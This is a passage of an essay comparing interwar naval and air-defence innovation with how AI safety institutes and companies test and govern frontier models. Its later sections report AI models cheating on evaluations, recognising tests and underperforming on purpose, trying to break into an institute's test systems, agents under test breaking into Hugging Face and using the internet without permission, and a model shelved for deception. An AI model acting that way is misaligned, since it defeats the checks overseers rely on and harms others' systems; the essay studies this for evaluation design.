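A sceptic could say that we don't need careers to explain which navies developed carriers, because geography roughly predicts the pattern. Tsukamoto quotes the military historian Eliot Cohen as saying that Japan and the United States pushed carriers because they expected to fight each other in the Pacific. Murray likewise calls Japan the obvious opponent for the American navy. A fleet crossing thousands of miles of ocean has to bring its own aircraft. Britain expected to fight partly in European waters, within reach of airfields, and it gave its new carriers armoured decks to survive attack from them. Italy had no carriers in operation before the war, and Germany never finished the one it started.

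Britain's older ships are another part of the explanation. The Washington Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States the same total tonnage of carriers. The Americans had only the small *Langley*, so they turned two unfinished battlecruisers into very large carriers. The British already had several carriers with limited room for aircraft and could not afford to replace them. In van Tol's phrase, the British were "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". A better career path for aviators would not have made room for more aircraft on those ships, but admirals who had come up through aviation might have fought harder for new ones.

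But geography doesn't explain why Britain lost its lead. Britain had the same coastline in 1918, when it was ahead of everyone, and its main naval war plan in the 1920s was also for a war against Japan. Geography also doesn't explain why the United States and Japan, which faced each other across the same ocean, made opposite choices about who should fly and who should command. The likely enemy seems to explain how badly each navy wanted carriers, but not who ran them.

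Some evidence also counts against the idea that career paths produce insight. Geoffrey Till, in his chapter in *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), concludes that all three navies underestimated air power at sea and differed only in degree, with the British the least perceptive and the Japanese the most. If he is right, the Japanese navy understood the carrier best even though it had the smallest share of officers among its pilots. Rosen's mechanism therefore explains how long a new idea lasts, and how well an organisation recovers from losses, more convincingly than it explains who has the idea first.

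### Who safety staff answer to

By analogy, Rosen's account suggests checking whom the testers report to, whether they control the computing power they need, whether their work leads to authority over releases, and how long they stay.

AISI answers to ministers in the British government's technology department, while CAISI answers to the Commerce Secretary and, increasingly, the White House. Both groups of testers have their own organisation and leadership, as American naval aviators did from 1921. CAISI's budget is only about an eighth of AISI's.

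Company safety teams depend more on individuals. At Google DeepMind, Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads a council that reviews the risks of very capable models. At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Under the policy in force then, he and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Legg and Kaplan made their names by helping to build powerful models, much as Moffett made his in battleships, so their colleagues have reason to take them seriously. However, a founder has a large financial interest in releasing models, while Moffett had no such interest in the fleet.

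### Computing power and the Superalignment team

A safety team without computing power is in much the same position as the Admiralty before 1939, which had carriers but did not control their aircraft. The best-documented case is OpenAI's. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a founder of the company, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

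OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, moving its members into other research groups. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team had never received the share it was promised and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team had a claim on resources but did not control them, whereas the Bureau of Aeronautics had control through its separate funds.

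John Schulman, another founder, took over the alignment work and then left for Anthropic that August. OpenAI disbanded a team that studied the world's readiness for advanced AI in October 2024, and another small team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. But the research continued. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI and Apollo Research published joint work on detecting and reducing scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. This is some evidence against Rosen, who would expect the work to fade once its specialists had lost their organisation. The research may have survived because a company that sells AI models needs them to do what users ask, so some alignment research pays for itself.

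AISI is better protected on this point because it has its own budget and priority access to government supercomputers. No company can cut off its research by refusing it computing time, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

### Authority over releases

The 1926 law gave American pilots senior posts to aim for, and government testers have no equivalent. In late 2024, *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, reported that AISI had evaluated 16 models. They expected the government to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards giving it power and independence. Two years later, the government has not done so. Someone who does well at AISI can gain a larger team and the attention of ministers, as Leung did, but not a vote on whether a model is released.

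In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of directors with authority to delay a release. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments that preserved the committee's role. This is a stronger check than most companies have. But the committee's members are directors from outside the company's staff, so a career spent testing models at OpenAI does not lead to a seat on it.

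The job of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to that of a carrier captain, since it includes a formal say in decisions about models. But Congress required carrier captains to have trained in aviation, and no comparable law requires the people who approve a model to have worked on testing one.

### How long they stay

CAISI's directors have not stayed nearly as long as Moffett's twelve years. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, and two more directors came and went in 2026. Whatever CAISI's staff know about testing, no director has stayed long enough to win an argument over budgets and then spend the money.

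AISI looks steadier. It has changed directors, but Leung has been there since the early months. Pay is a difficulty, though. AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, much of it an allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness, the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, at $555,000 plus shares. The OpenAI job is more senior, so the gap between similar jobs is probably smaller, but it is still wide enough to make it natural for people to leave AISI after two or three years.

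High pay has not kept people in their jobs at the companies either. OpenAI's Preparedness team had already lost two heads by the time of that advertisement, and the company hired someone from Anthropic to fill the post in February 2026. That same month Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. These individual cases may be misleading, because people who leave quietly or stay for years attract no coverage. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to publish a turnover rate.

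A naval pilot who resigned in 1925 could not join another American navy and usually lost his influence over doctrine, whereas Leike and Schulman could continue the same work at a competitor. A departure can therefore weaken one team while spreading its methods to another, so Rosen's test is a better guide to what happens to a particular team than to what happens to an idea.

A promotion path could also cause a problem in AI testing that it did not cause in the Navy. American naval aviators rose by showing what carriers could do, and the Navy wanted them to believe in carriers. A tester who rises inside a company gains shares, colleagues and a reputation, all of which benefit when a model is released on time. Companies that want credible warnings from senior testers probably need to give them control over test plans and computing power while keeping their pay and promotion separate from the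 release schedule.

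## Wargames, exercises and experiments

Laws and promotions gave American aviators a future in the Navy, but the Navy still had to work out how to fight with a carrier. It had none in 1921, so officers began with wargames, using model ships on the floor of the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. They tested the more promising ideas on a real ship and then in exercises with the whole fleet, and used the results to correct the rules of the next game at Newport.

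### The games at Newport

*'A Fundamental Weapon'* (Horwood and Price, 2021) uses the college's archives to show how the games worked. Students played strategic games on maps and tactical games with models, each assigned the speed, strength and gunnery of a real ship. The staff updated these figures as new information came in. The American fleet was Blue, the Japanese Orange and the British Red. The Royal Navy was a useful opponent to practise against, even though war with Britain was unlikely, because it was large and knew more about carriers than anyone else.

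In February 1921 a congressman asked William Sims, the college's president, whether other officers shared his enthusiasm for naval aircraft. Sims answered that the college would play a wargame, with half the officers commanding a fleet strong in carriers and the other half a fleet of battleships. He wouldn't say which side most officers favoured until they had settled the rules. He had good reason to be careful, because the rules for how many bombs hit and how much damage each one does can determine the outcome before play begins, and in 1921 there was little evidence for either number.

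Some of the rules came from pilots. Murray quotes Harris Lanning, who ran the tactics department and let students who disliked the standard tactics look for better ones. These students could use aircraft almost as they liked, as long as the planes did only what airmen said real ones could do.

In a game at the end of 1923, Blue had five carriers and Red had four. Most of the play concerned the battleships, but Blue also launched 200 aircraft, which damaged Red's carriers and one of its battleships. The players concluded that a fleet should concentrate its aircraft in one strike, aim first at the enemy's carriers, and plan its air defense.

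### Why carriers reward the first strike

Two lines of battleships fire at each other fairly steadily, and a ship that has disabled its target can turn its guns on the next one. A carrier launches its aircraft together and can then do little until they have returned and been refuelled and rearmed. Murray considers this difference between a stream of gunfire and a pulse of aircraft the most important insight of the Newport games.

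A small example based on the fleets of 1923 shows why it matters. Blue has five carriers and Red has four. Each carrier has 40 attack aircraft, which matches the 200 that Blue launched. The other assumptions are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. One aircraft in 20 scores a hit, hits spread evenly, and two hits put a carrier out of action. Neither side shoots down any aircraft, and the first strike arrives before the other side has launched.

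| Who strikes first | Opening strike | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 200 aircraft score 10 hits and disable all 4 Red carriers | None | Blue keeps all 5 carriers |
| Red | 160 aircraft score 8 hits and disable 4 of the 5 Blue carriers | 40 aircraft score 2 hits and disable 1 Red carrier | Red has 3 carriers left and finishes off Blue's last one |
| Both at once | Blue scores 10 hits and Red scores 8 | – | Blue has 1 carrier left and Red has none |

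Red has the smaller fleet and still wins if it strikes first.

Now suppose that five battleships fight four of equal quality, and that each needs 20 minutes of steady fire to disable an enemy ship. Under a rule that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War, the difference between the squares of the two fleets' strengths stays constant:

B² − R² = 5² − 4² = 9

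Blue therefore has the square root of 9, or three, ships left when Red has none. If Red fires for two minutes before Blue can answer, its four ships destroy 4 × 2/20 = 0.4 of a ship. This leaves Blue with the equivalent of 4.6 ships, and since 4.6² − 4² is about 5.2, Blue still wins with about 2.3 ships left. Red's head start reduces Blue's surviving force by less than one battleship, whereas the carrier fleet lost its battle because of the head start.

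The size of this effect depends on how much damage one strike does. If only one aircraft in 40 scored a hit, Red could still win by striking first, but it would need several exchanges and would finish with about one carrier. Carrier aircraft of the early 1920s could lift only small bombs, so the real advantage of striking first was probably closer to this weaker case.

The finding also held only for a time. Jones reports that by early 1944 American carriers had moved from single pulses to a continuous flow of aircraft over the target. By then the Americans usually had control of the air and enough carriers to take turns launching.

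### Reeves and the *Langley*

If the size of a strike matters so much, so does the number of aircraft a carrier can launch at once. Joseph Reeves took this idea from Newport to sea. He had attended the college in 1923, then run its tactics department and supervised the games of 1924–25. In 1925 he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft and of experiments on the *Langley*, the Navy's first carrier. According to Naval Gazing (2025), he began by telling his airmen in a lecture that they had no coordinated tactics and "no conception of the capabilities and limitations of the air force", then gave them a list of questions to answer.

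The *Langley* could operate 14 aircraft when Reeves arrived and 48 a year later. Landing had caused much of the delay, because the crew had to clear each plane off the deck before the next could come in. The crew put a barrier of cables across the deck so that they could park planes in front of it while others landed behind it. They also learned to refuel and rearm faster. On the figures in the example above, 14 bombers would score 0.7 hits on average, while 48 would score 2.4, enough to disable a carrier. No game could have shown how to achieve this, because the obstacle was handling real aircraft on a crowded deck.

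### What the fleet taught the college

The carrier *Langley* first joined the annual fleet exercise in March 1925, off California. *Flattops in the War Games* (MacDonald) notes that the four earlier exercises had no working carrier. *To Train the Fleet for War* (Nofi, 2010) examines each of these exercises, called "fleet problems", and StrategyPage's *Book Review* of the book counts 21 between 1923 and 1940. One ship often had to stand for several imaginary ones. The Navy also had to play both sides, and it could not realistically practise a war with Japan in Japanese waters.

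The games had none of these limits but depended heavily on assumed hit rates, so the two methods partly made up for each other's weaknesses. Instructors from Newport often served as umpires at sea, then applied what they had seen to the next games at the college.

A January 1925 game shows why the college needed this correction. Red had six small carriers and Blue had two large ones. When the umpires stopped play after 87 moves, bombs had wrecked both of Blue's flight decks, but all six Red carriers could still operate. Red's aircraft could therefore direct its battleships' fire at targets the gunners could not see. The college staff concluded that several small carriers were better than two large ones and recommended building more small ones.

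This was a reasonable reading of that game, but the Navy abandoned it after gaining experience at sea. The Navy did build one fairly small carrier, the *Ranger*, which entered service in 1934. By then the Navy had worked for several years with two very large carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and it made its next carriers bigger than the *Ranger*. The *Ranger* spent most of the Second World War in the Atlantic.

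Exercises at sea were also open to interpretation. In the 1929 exercise, the *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a surprise attack on the Panama Canal. At the meeting afterwards, the admiral in command predicted that the Navy would come to accept Reeves's plan for a fast force built around carriers. According to Jones, the official evaluation was more cautious and emphasised what had gone wrong. This caution was partly justified, since umpires ruled the *Saratoga* sunk later that day. But when carrier aircraft made a successful mock attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932, the official response was much the same.

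The college had more influence on war plans. Norman Friedman, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, describes the month-long "Big Game" held at the end of each year. Comments on the 1933 game led the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the Pacific war plan, and the Navy carried out the revised plan in 1943–45. Yet the college then lost its place in the Chief's office, and the Navy stopped asking for its views on ship design. The Navy's war planners still had to have taken part in the games.

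In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) calls gaming's contribution to victory enormous and perhaps decisive. Admiral Chester Nimitz went somewhat too far when he said in 1960 that the college had replayed the war with Japan in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. In August 1942, Japanese cruisers surprised an Allied force at night off Savo Island and sank four of its cruisers, a defeat that Murray attributes to American underestimation of the Japanese navy. The historian John Lillard, quoted by Horwood and Price, seems closer to the evidence in his view that the college taught officers how to make decisions without telling them what to decide. That would also explain how the U.S. Navy could adapt so quickly after 1942 despite starting the war without a finished carrier doctrine.

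### How games mislead

An umpire who knows which result his superiors expect may find ways to produce it. Before 1914 the German army ended its annual manoeuvres with a cavalry charge led by the Kaiser, and umpires were unlikely to rule that machine guns would have stopped it. Murray describes a similar fault in the interwar French army, whose commanders used exercises to confirm what they already believed. Officers who disagreed needed the high command's permission to publish.

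A script can have the same effect without the umpire's involvement, because a commander who has to follow it can't show what its author overlooked. The RAF did not give both opposing commanders complete freedom of action until 1930, according to its report *Some Lessons of the Air Exercises 1930*.

The British Army's exercise of September 1934 combined both problems. It tested a "Mobile Force" made up of Hobart's tank brigade and a brigade of motorised infantry. George Lindsay, another advocate of mechanisation, commanded the force, with the task of raiding targets behind an ordinary infantry division. Hobart's brigade was mobile. A press report, *Tanks Come Home*, describes its longest march so far, most of it in the dark.

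John Burnett-Stuart, the general running the exercise, worried that easy victories for tanks were demoralising the infantry. He set a scenario that left the Mobile Force little time and few routes, and his umpires held up its columns with imaginary air attacks and demolished bridges. The raid failed and Lindsay's reputation suffered. He soon left for a post in India.

The umpires don't deserve all the blame. Lindsay and Hobart disagreed about the plan, and their two brigades had barely trained together. Burnett-Stuart was not opposed to tanks, and he could have argued that a new force should face a hard test. But he used one exercise both to test the Mobile Force and to raise the infantry's morale, so the result couldn't show how well such a force would do under conditions that weren't chosen for morale.

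The best-known Japanese case comes from May 1942, when naval staff rehearsed the attack on Midway. An umpire, Masatake Okumiya, rolled dice to decide the result of an attack by American land-based bombers and ruled that they had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* was still ruled sunk, but it reappeared in the next stage. American aircraft sank both carriers in the actual battle a month later.

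Okumiya told this story in a book he wrote with another officer after the war, so it may flatter him. Ugaki's ruling was also more reasonable than it sounds. Three hits was a better forecast than nine, because in the real battle the bombers based on Midway hit none of the Japanese carriers. Dive-bombers from American carriers sank them. Ugaki's mistake was to move on after the ruling without working out what the fleet would do if attackers caught it with its own aircraft away, as they had in the game.

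It can therefore be hard to tell whether an umpire is protecting a result or correcting a mistake. It is easier if the rule predates the result. AISI's habit of writing down its methods before it receives a model is useful because a tester can otherwise always find a technical excuse for discarding an awkward score.

### What each kind of AI test can show

People who test AI also use methods that range from cheap and artificial to slow and realistic. The pairings below are analogies, some looser than others.

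| AI test | Nearest interwar practice | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Written problems in a staff college | What a model knows, across many subjects | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Simulated tasks | Games at Newport | Whether a model can complete a chain of steps under fixed rules | How it would cope with anything the designers left out |
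| Expert red teaming | An opponent free to choose his own plan | Dangers the testers had not thought of | How often they would occur, since experts usually try a scenario once |
| Uplift studies | Trials on the *Langley* | Whether people achieve more with the model's help | The effect of later models, or of help that rarely succeeds |
| Tabletop exercises for officials | Map games for commanders | Confusion about who decides and who tells whom | What a model can do, because the organisers assume it |
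| Joint tests by several institutes | Fleet exercises with outside umpires | Whether the result depends on who runs the test | Errors that all the institutes share |

The AI Security Institute divides expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model, into two forms. In one, the experts check whether the model will help with the known steps of a particular crime. In the other, they give it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. The difference is similar to that between an RAF commander before 1930 and after. A fixed scenario is easier to repeat on the next model, but an open goal is more likely to reveal something new.

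Designers decide what counts in a simulated task, which is the same weakness the Newport games had. AISI's cyber ranges had no active defenders, for example, much as the games of the early 1920s had no aircraft able to sink a carrier. The college could change its rules as better aircraft arrived. An institute can likewise add defenders to a range, but it will rarely see a real attack in enough detail to check whether those defenders are realistic.

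Question sets are the cheapest of these tests, and institutes depend on them most. AISI wants question-set scores to roughly match what experts and uplift studies find later, but only the slower tests can show whether they do.

### The laboratory trial of 2026

The most direct evidence so far comes from biology. By 2025 the best models far outscored PhD-level experts on the written biology questions in AISI's trends report. Someone who saw only those scores might have expected a beginner to do much better in a laboratory with such a model.

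Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with biology tasks in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or only the internet. On the main measure, completion of a core set of tasks, the groups did not differ significantly. About 5 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet-only group.

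A model can describe a procedure well without being able to steady a beginner's hands or notice that a sample looks wrong, and beginners may not know what to ask. Like Reeves's crew, the researchers worked in a setting where practical obstacles could appear. A written test leaves out most of these obstacles.

But the trial is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, because so few people in either group finished that it was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, even if AI help had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times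 as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.7 to 2.6, so AI could have made success less likely or much more likely.

The study also used models from mid-2025. Its results came out in February 2026, and by the end of that year developers had released several newer generations. Uplift studies take so long that people have nearly always stopped using the models by the time the results appear. An institute could regularly repeat a smaller trial and use it to recalibrate its question sets, as umpires from the fleet recalibrated the games. For now, the safest reading is that high scores on written tests greatly overstated how much a novice could do with 2025 models, though the gap may be narrower with today's models.

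### Exercises for officials and joint tests

A tabletop exercise asks officials to respond to an imagined crisis in stages. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran one on an AI security incident, with participants from government and AI companies. It held another in September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. This is a good example of exercises changing written rules, although the agency had planned the playbook from the start.

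These exercises don't measure how dangerous models are, because the organisers write the model's abilities into the scenario. If they assume a model that can shut down a power grid, the officials will spend the day dealing with a power cut. That is fine for finding out who has the authority to call a company at night, but misleading if someone later quotes the exercise as evidence that a model could cause the power cut. Sims saw this problem in 1921, when he wouldn't predict a result before he knew the rules.

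Joint tests check the institutes' methods as much as the model. The international network of institutes began them in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents in several languages. If two institutes test the same model and get different scores, the cause must be chance or a difference in method, such as how they translate a question or grade an answer. An institute working alone might never notice that its methods were affecting its scores.

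Agreement between institutes is harder to interpret. Many of them use AISI's Inspect software, and they read one another's guidance, so they may agree because they make the same mistake. The joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI is stronger evidence than an assessment by either institute alone, but weaker than two independent assessments would be. Joint tests also work best on material that everyone may see, which tends to exclude the most sensitive questions about weapons.

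### When the model cheats or recognises the test

A biased umpire distorts the record of what happened in an exercise. A model's own behaviour can similarly distort the results of a test, even if every tester is honest.

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any forbidden or out-of-scope action that a model takes as a shortcut to its goal, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. Common examples were searching the internet for the solution and attacking the software that ran the test. Every model AISI examined cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each model. More capable models didn't cheat more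 often, which suggests that the rate depends largely on how a developer trains its models.

An attempt to cheat affects the score only if it works and nobody notices. If a model can honestly solve 40 per cent of the tasks and gets away with cheating on a tenth of the rest, the tester will record a score of 46 per cent.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. The models AISI questioned called their cheating wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore uses another AI model to search the records of each run for cheating, and its staff also review the records by hand. AISI says that, as far as it knows, no model has cheated undetected in its published results. This is reassuring about the kinds of cheating AISI knows how to look for, but it can't count the cases it missed. Cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation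 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Recognising a test does more damage when testers want to know how a model tends to behave. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 per cent of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. The tester will see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of tests:

(1 − 0.9) × 10% = 1%

Running ten times as many tests will only give a more precise estimate of 1 per cent, when the true figure is 10. Recognition can also make a capability score too low, if the model does badly on purpose. A tester who finds both cheating and recognition in the same results can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

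The comparison with an umpire doesn't extend to the remedy. The British Army could have replaced Burnett-Stuart's umpires, and the Japanese navy could have accepted the result of Okumiya's dice. A tester can't replace the model, because the model is what is being tested. Testers can instead make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use and check them by other means.

One such check came about by accident, when AISI set up a cyber test wrongly and made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's own test systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert. Testers could deliberately include a few impossible tasks in their tests. Any success on these tasks must be cheating, so testers could use the success rate to judge how far to trust the other scores.

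## From detection to decision

Once testers trust a result, somebody still has to act on it. Britain's air defence is the best-known interwar example of a service that worked out in advance how to do this. The British advantage came from what people did after a radar station detected an aircraft. Germany also had radar, and some of its sets were better. The German Freya used a much shorter wavelength than the British Chain Home stations, and its aerial could turn, while a Chain Home station could detect only aircraft in front of it.

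### From Daventry to Biggin Hill

In the summer of 1934 the RAF held exercises with up to 350 aircraft, about half attacking London and half defending it. The defenders did so badly that the organisers began telling the fighter controllers exactly where the bombers were. Even then, 70 per cent of the bombers reached London without seeing a fighter. Knowing the enemy's position was evidently not enough, because the controllers had no quick way to work out an interception course from it for their pilots.

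That winter the Air Ministry set up a small committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard to look for better methods. Brunetti-Lihach credits Hugh Dowding, then responsible for the RAF's research, with founding it, but the proposal came from Harry Wimperis, the ministry's director of scientific research. One early question was whether a radio "death ray" could stop an aircraft engine. Arnold Wilkins, assistant to the radio expert Robert Watson-Watt, calculated that such a ray would need far too much energy. But he remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed that passing aircraft disturbed radio reception, and he suggested using this effect to detect aircraft.

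Dowding wanted a demonstration before he funded the work. On 26 February 1935, Watson-Watt and Wilkins used a BBC transmitter at Daventry and a receiver in a van to detect radio waves reflected by a bomber flying nearby. Dowding released the money, and by that summer experimental sets could detect a bomber about 60 miles away.

Tizard then asked what fighters could do with the fifteen minutes' warning that radar might give them. Trials began in the summer of 1936 at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, and lasted seven months. The radar chain did not exist yet, so the organisers assumed what information it would supply. Fighters practised intercepting civilian airliners and RAF bombers. At first the controllers worked out each course with trigonometry and mechanical calculators. Eventually the station commander, Eustace Grenfell, lost patience with the machines and directed a perfect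 interception by eye.

Tizard supplied a rule that was nearly as quick. The controller imagines a line from the fighters to the bombers. If the bombers' course makes an angle θ with that line, he sends the fighters off at the same angle from their own end. The two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed reach the meeting point together. If they start a distance d apart, each flies

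s = d / (2 cos θ)

If the aircraft are 20 miles apart and the angle is 60 degrees, each flies 20 miles, which takes six minutes at 200 miles an hour. By the end of 1936, controllers using this method succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time if they knew the bombers' height and it stayed the same. The rate fell to about 60 per cent if the bombers changed height or the fighters arrived below them. The RAF therefore knew how to use radar, and that height was the most important measurement, before it had a working chain of stations.

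### How a raid became an order

By the summer of 1940 a radar contact followed a fixed route:

1. Operators at coastal stations, about 25 miles apart, measured a raid's position and height and telephoned their reports to Fighter Command's headquarters at Bentley Priory, near London.
2. In the filter room there, plotters put a counter on a large map for each report. Every station had its own errors, so two of them often placed the same raid in different spots. Staff judged which reports belonged together and gave each raid a single track number.
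3. They passed the track to the regional headquarters, called groups, and to the smaller sectors within each group. Staff there marked it on plotting tables. The colour of the markers changed every five minutes, which made old information easy to spot.
4. The group commander chose which squadrons to send, using a board that showed which could be in the air in two, five or twenty minutes.
5. The sector controller ordered a squadron to take off and steered it by radio until the pilots could see the enemy. Direction-finding stations located the fighters from a signal that their radios sent automatically.

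Radar covered only the sea, so volunteers of the Observer Corps tracked raids by eye and ear once they had crossed the coast.

The route had to be fixed because there was so little time, as a rough calculation shows. A raid flying at 180 miles an hour covers 60 miles in 20 minutes. If a squadron needs five minutes to take off and another 13 to climb to 20,000 feet, only two minutes remain for reporting, plotting and deciding. In practice, stations in Kent often detected raids still forming up over France, which gave the controllers longer. But there was never time to ask a minister, or even Dowding, whether to respond, so Dowding had delegated that decision in advance.

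Pilots did not automatically accept orders from people in an office. The RAF usually chose former pilots to run the sectors, and Dowding and Tizard personally impressed on pilots that they had to follow the controllers' instructions instead of hunting for targets themselves.

In 1939 a few scientists from the radar research station moved to Fighter Command's headquarters to study how the system worked in practice. In January 1940 they reported that the filter room had taken on too much and was doing it badly. Either their report was too harsh or the staff had fixed the worst faults by the summer. Because the scientists worked beside the operators, Dowding could hear about such problems months before German attacks would have exposed them.

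Before radar, an interception rate of 30 to 50 per cent was very good for fighters. In the Battle of Britain, the average was reportedly around 90 per cent. That figure comes from a wartime British government account published in 1941, so it may overstate the system's performance. German commanders did later say, however, that they had no comparable system.

Some of this predated Dowding. In the First World War, Edward Ashmore built a network around London in which observers telephoned a central room and staff moved wooden blocks across a map. This supports Rosen's argument that the RAF had much of the system before ministers chose to favour fighters in 1937.

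The system also had a gap in its chain of command. A group commander could ask a neighbouring group for help but could not demand it. Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the group north of London, several times failed to cover the southern group's airfields because he preferred to assemble large formations, which often arrived late.

### Germany and Hawaii

On 18 December 1939 a Freya radar station detected British bombers approaching the German coast about an hour before they arrived. Its operators had no direct way to tell the fighter pilots. Germany sent up more than 100 aircraft, but fewer than half found the bombers. The fighters still shot down about half of the British force, so German commanders could easily have concluded that their arrangements worked.

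Germany had less reason than Britain to build a control system before the war, because it expected to do most of the bombing. It built one after British raids made it necessary. In its later night-fighter system, one radar followed a bomber and another followed the fighter, and operators projected both as coloured spots onto a glass table. German engineers could clearly design such a system, but Britain already had one when the Luftwaffe attacked in 1940. A German intelligence report that July did not mention the British control network.

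The American case is closer to a failure of procedure. On 7 December 1941, the radar station at Opana in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft about an hour before they reached Pearl Harbor. The operators telephoned the information centre, where most of the staff had gone off duty. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who had almost no experience of the job, knew that some American bombers were due from California. He assumed the station had detected those bombers and did not pass on the warning.

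Tyler's guess was reasonable given what he knew. He could not identify the aircraft, and nobody had given him a procedure for handling an unexplained contact. Even a perfect response would have given the defenders less than an hour's warning, which might have saved lives and aircraft but would probably not have stopped the attack.

### Where an alarming AI result goes

By analogy, one can ask who receives an alarming result from any AI test, how fast it reaches them and what they must then do.

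Suppose AISI is testing a model before release, and automated tests show a large jump in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Staff check whether the model cheated, and experts may then spend several weeks examining it if the release date allows. AISI tells the developer what it found, so that the company can strengthen its safeguards or delay the release, and also informs the government. Ilott and Leung wrote that evaluations give governments evidence for deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

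The steps after that are vague. AISI has no statutory power to make the company respond, and a minister who wanted to delay the release would probably have to persuade the company's leaders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 28 governments and other partners agreed that models should not have certain abilities, such as helping people make chemical or biological weapons, without suitable safeguards. But later that year, Ilott and Leung noted that governments still had to settle the exact thresholds and agree how to respond when a model approached one.

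They also stressed that AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates". This caution makes silence from AISI hard to interpret. AISI might have found nothing, run out of time, or told the company about a problem in private. It cannot publish all its results because some are sensitive.

A company's safety framework usually gives a clearer route to a decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff report on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. An internal advisory group reviews these reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or his appointee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. If the model reaches the "high" level in a category, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it, and if it reaches the "critical" level, during development as well.

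| Alarm | Who receives it | How fast | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| British coastal station, 1940 | Filter room, then group and sector | Minutes | Decide whether to send fighters, and which |
| Opana station, 1941 | One junior officer | Minutes | Use his own judgement |
| AISI test before release | The developer and the British government | Days to weeks | Nothing that the law requires |
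| OpenAI capability threshold | Advisory group, then chief executive | Before release | Have adequate safeguards in place |

OpenAI's procedure suits a release decision, which people can take over several days, but an alarm during a test needs a quicker response. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the company's own report on an incident in July 2026, when agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff on call traced it to the agents and decided that the evaluation could continue. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

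As at Opana, the equipment worked and a person then judged that the warning did not require action. But OpenAI's staff had a better chance than Tyler, because they had traced the activity to its source and had weeks rather than an hour.

Two OpenAI employees also warned top executives directly, months before the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which carried a New York Times investigation. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. They had the authority to act on the warning, but they were also responsible for the release date.

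### Results that changed a release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown a high level of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. This ability makes a model more useful, but it also makes a tendency to exceed instructions more dangerous.

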